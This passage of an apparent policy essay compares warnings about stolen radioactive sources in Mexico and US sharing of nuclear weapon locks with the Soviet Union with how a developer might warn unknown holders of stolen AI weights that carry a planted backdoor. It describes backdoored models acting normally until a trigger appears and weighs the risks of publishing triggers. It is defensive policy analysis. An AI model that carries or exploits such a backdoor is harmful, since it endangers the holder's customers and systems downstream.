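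This method doesn't require knowing who the operators are, so it could detect a stolen model that a firm was offering to the public under another name without knowing it was stolen. The developer could use it to make a first estimate of how often unknown holders of that kind respond to a warning. The sample would not include a state service that runs its copy on a closed network, whether or not it had followed the advice.

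## Case reports: public warnings meant for thieves and rivals

Officials outside AI have had to warn people about dangerous things those people should not have had. In Mexico, thieves who steal a truck sometimes also take a radioactive source, a sealed piece of radioactive material used to treat cancer or inspect welds. The police don't know who has it, and the thieves may not know what it is. During the Cold War, by contrast, American officials knew who held the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. They did not want to improve those weapons, but an unauthorised launch could have killed Americans.

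### The cobalt theft of December 2013

*The Radiological Incident in Hueypoxtla* (2022), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) produced with the Mexican nuclear regulator, CNSNS, describes in detail the theft of a truck carrying part of an old radiotherapy machine to a waste store. Armed robbers took the truck from a driver and his assistant while they were resting at a petrol station north of Mexico City. The machine contained cobalt-60, which was safe to be near while its shielding was intact. Without shielding, that amount would probably kill anyone who stayed close to it for between a few minutes and an hour.

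| Local time | Where the cobalt was | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December, about 02:00 | The robbers took it with the truck. | Nobody had told them yet. |
| 2 December, 08:13 | The robbers sold the truck and machine to a scrap dealer at some point that day. Five workers took the machine apart, and one fell ill. | The transport company reported the theft to CNSNS. |
| 2 December, 13:00 | Probably still with the robbers or the scrap workers. | They sent a bulletin to federal agencies, seven states and Mexico City, with the hazards, instructions and telephone numbers. |
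| 3 December, early morning | The scrap workers dumped it in a field near Hueypoxtla. A farmworker picked it up and hid it under straw. | They had not yet told the IAEA. |
| 3 December, later | In the field. | CNSNS notified the IAEA and began searching. Mexico had issued a press statement by then, but the IAEA doesn't give the hour. |
| 4 December | Police found the empty machine part, then high radiation in the field. | The IAEA published a notice, and officials spoke to local people. |
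| 10 December | A police robot put it in a shielded container. | They arranged an escort to a nuclear research institute. |

The IAEA credits public information with making the people involved in the theft aware of the danger, so that they "immediately disposed of the truck and device", but its own chronology makes this doubtful. The robbers had already sold the machine, and scrap workers dumped the source after a 16-year-old at the scrapyard had become dizzy and started vomiting. The only bulletin that the IAEA places before the dumping went to governments. A press statement might have come out on the evening of 2 December, so a warning could have played some part, but the illness would have been reason enough to get rid of the source.

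The public notices also gave advice that was already out of date. On 4 December, the IAEA (2013) warned that the source could be extremely dangerous outside its shielding. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radioactive theft* (2013) reported that officials saw no health risk if the thieves left the container shut. By then the cobalt had been out of its container for more than a day. A notice about copied weights could have the same problem if the holder has already altered the copy, so it should include advice for altered copies.

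The evidence that the warning helped bystanders is stronger. When police came to Hueypoxtla to check a report of a similar truck, the farmworker told them about a suspicious metal object behind his house, which turned out to be the empty machine part. Three days later he showed them where the cobalt was. But the warning came too late to protect him, because he had already carried the source on his shoulder. Doctors later found radiation injuries there and on his leg.

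The scrap workers had made themselves safer by dumping the source, but they had put him in danger. A firm that learned of a backdoor in its "custom" model could likewise put a buyer at risk by quietly reselling it. An advisory should therefore tell holders not to pass the copy to anyone else.

The scrap workers also had reasons not to ring the number in a bulletin. Police arrested all five and sent them to hospital before handing them over to prosecutors, who later charged seven people with offences including receiving a stolen vehicle and abandoning radioactive substances. A developer can't promise that a holder won't face criminal charges, but it could promise not to sue firms that bought a stolen model in good faith and came forward.

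Officials told anyone who might have been near the source to report to a hospital, and a further 60 to 70 people came forward for tests but showed no signs of overexposure. At a meeting with residents, the crowd became so agitated that police had to escort the officials out. A vague notice about a renamed model could likewise lead many firms to search for a backdoor in models that don't have one.

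### The warning that should have travelled with the truck

The truck should have carried radiation signs on both sides, but none were visible. A blanket hid other radiation labels, and the container itself had none. The transport company had also provided no security and let the driver stop overnight at petrol stations. CNSNS concluded that the theft and the dismantling would very probably not have happened if the company had followed the rules on security, stops and labelling.

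A label can reach a holder who never sees the news, because it stays with the object. Before any theft, a developer could similarly store a short text file with each copy of the weights. The file would identify the model and give the address of a page where the developer posts advisories. It couldn't describe a flaw that nobody had found yet, but a holder could check the page later. A thief who wanted to sell the model under another name would delete the file. It would be more likely to survive if the thief copied a whole folder and passed it on without looking closely.

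### Later thefts in Mexico

On 13 April 2015, thieves in Tabasco, Mexico, took a toolbox-sized container of iridium-192. *Mexico scrambles to find stolen radioactive material* (Thomet, 2015) reports that the interior ministry issued an alert in five states two days later, and that officials asked the public for help the day after that. Anyone who found the material was to keep others at a safe distance and contact the local authorities (UPI, 2015). On 22 April, an emergency call led the authorities to the container under a pedestrian bridge. *Stolen radioactive capsule found* (DW, 2015) quotes an official as saying there were no signs anyone had opened it.

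The warning came before the recovery, but it's unclear whether it came before the thieves abandoned the container, since the coverage doesn't establish how long it had been under the bridge. The call may have come from a passer-by who had heard the appeal, or from the thieves themselves. According to *Mexico recovers stolen radioactive material* (Barros, 2015), officials believed that the thieves had wanted other goods and hadn't known what they were taking, as in three earlier thefts since 2013. The authorities recovered the material every time. Thieves like these might throw away a heavy box they had no use for even without a warning.

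Two thefts in 2021 ended faster. In February, according to the IAEA (2021), the company that owned a stolen iridium source told CNSNS that it had recovered the source two days after the robbery. In April, CNSNS told the IAEA about another theft and the source's safe recovery at the same time, again within two days. If the IAEA hadn't heard of the second theft before then, an international notice couldn't have prompted the recovery, though Mexican officials may have issued a local alert.

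These cases can't show how much a warning changes what thieves do. Officials probably publicise the most dangerous thefts most widely, and a source that turns up within hours may never get a public alert. A fair comparison would require knowing when the thieves got rid of each source, which is much harder to establish than when the police found it.

### Locks on a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In December 1962 John McNaughton, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, discussed such locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Soviet officials could read the speech. It is hard to tell how much it influenced them, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons has its own reasons to lock them.

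RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats American cooperation with the Soviet Union on these locks as a precedent for AI. The United States may again want to keep a competitor safer to protect itself. The precedent shows that a state can have good reasons to help a rival manage something dangerous, but it involved known governments, so it gives only limited support for broadcasting warnings to strangers.

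The idea of a weapon lock is also easier to share than the lock itself, because an official can explain that a weapon can be made to require a code without describing the mechanism or revealing any country's codes. A developer can similarly announce that its old model has a backdoor and keep the trigger secret. But this announcement helps a rival less, because its engineers still have to find the backdoor, whereas they can start designing a lock once they hear that one is possible.

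Sharing more than the basic idea is harder. RAND draws two lessons from the episode:

- A history of contact between experts on both sides can be critical to later cooperation. A developer has no such history with a thief it can't identify. If it suspects a particular state, scientists who already know each other might be able to pass on a warning that the state would ignore in a press release.
- Help with safety can also improve a rival's capabilities. RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss how each side manages risks and reports incidents.

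Following the second lesson, the developer could publish an unusual advisory that describes how it discovered the tampering and recommends that nobody run AI-written code in a power station without a separate review. A state could follow this advice without believing the developer's claims about this model or admitting to having a copy, because the advice would apply to any model. The advisory wouldn't explain how to repair the old model, so it would do little to make the stolen copy more useful.

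*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the risks of working with a rival depend on the area of safety research. It considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. An advisory could do any of these, depending on whether the developer publishes a fix, the affected training checkpoints or the flaw's trigger.

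The United States also had a simpler interest in the locks on Soviet weapons than a developer has in repairing a stolen model, because almost any unauthorised use of a Soviet weapon would have been a disaster for both countries. A backdoor in a rival's copy of a model might endanger air traffic across the border or only disrupt the rival's spying tools, and the developer usually can't tell which.

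A government that suspected one particular state could warn it privately, without revealing the trigger to anyone else. But the message would reveal that the government suspected a theft, and perhaps how it had found out. A public notice to all users of the old model would reach many more people but give away less about the investigation.

### How copied weights compare

| | Stolen cobalt | A rival's unlocked nuclear weapons | Copied weights with a planted backdoor |
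|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder see the danger? | Not by looking, but a radiation detector shows it, and illness can follow within a day. | Largely. A state can inspect its own weapons and procedures. | Rarely. The model behaves normally until a request contains the trigger. |
| Is the holder at risk? | Yes, and usually before anyone else. | Yes, from unauthorised use and from retaliation. | Partly. The holder's customers may lose more. |
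| Is there a simple protective act? | Leave it shut, keep away and call for help. | No. Engineers have to design and fit the locks. | Stop using the model or check the code it writes. Repair takes skill. |
| Does the warning help misuse? | Somewhat. A thief learns that the object can hurt people. | Not much, if it leaves out designs and codes. | Very little if it describes only symptoms, and a great deal if it includes the trigger. |

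A warning about a backdoor could be more useful than a warning about cobalt, because a backdoor is harder to notice. A colleague's illness alerted the scrap workers that something was wrong. Somebody running a backdoored model might get no sign for months, and when a customer's system failed, the security hole could look like an ordinary programming mistake. But officials' claims about a backdoor would also be harder to check, because there is no equivalent of the detector that a holder of cobalt can get from any supplier. Researchers' scanners may eventually come close.

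The cobalt warnings also appealed to self-interest. Even a thief who cared about no one else had a reason to keep the container shut, because doing so protected him as well as everyone nearby. An innocent firm with a backdoored model has some of the same motive, because it stands to lose customers. A group that uses a stolen model for hacking has no such motive to heed a warning about that dangerous capability, because the capability puts the group itself in little danger.

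People handling a radioactive source also had little to lose by doing the right thing. Whoever left the iridium under a bridge probably couldn't have used it. A firm that stops using its model may have to rebuild a product, so it has more reason to doubt the notice or delay acting on it. There was also only one cobalt source, so the danger ended once the robot had put it in a container. When a firm deletes its copy of the weights, the seller still has a copy, as does anyone else the seller sold one to, and the developer can't check whether the firm really deleted its own.

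A criminal who learned from the news that he had stolen radioactive cobalt might think of using it for extortion, but he would risk his life if he took it out of its shielding. Typing a backdoor's trigger phrase carries no such risk. The authorities could therefore name the material and publish its strength with less concern than a developer should have about publishing a trigger.

On the day of the theft, CNSNS worked out that the cobalt had decayed to about 95 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. The IAEA's notice of 5 December still gave 111, which was about 17% too high, but the advice to keep away was right at either figure.
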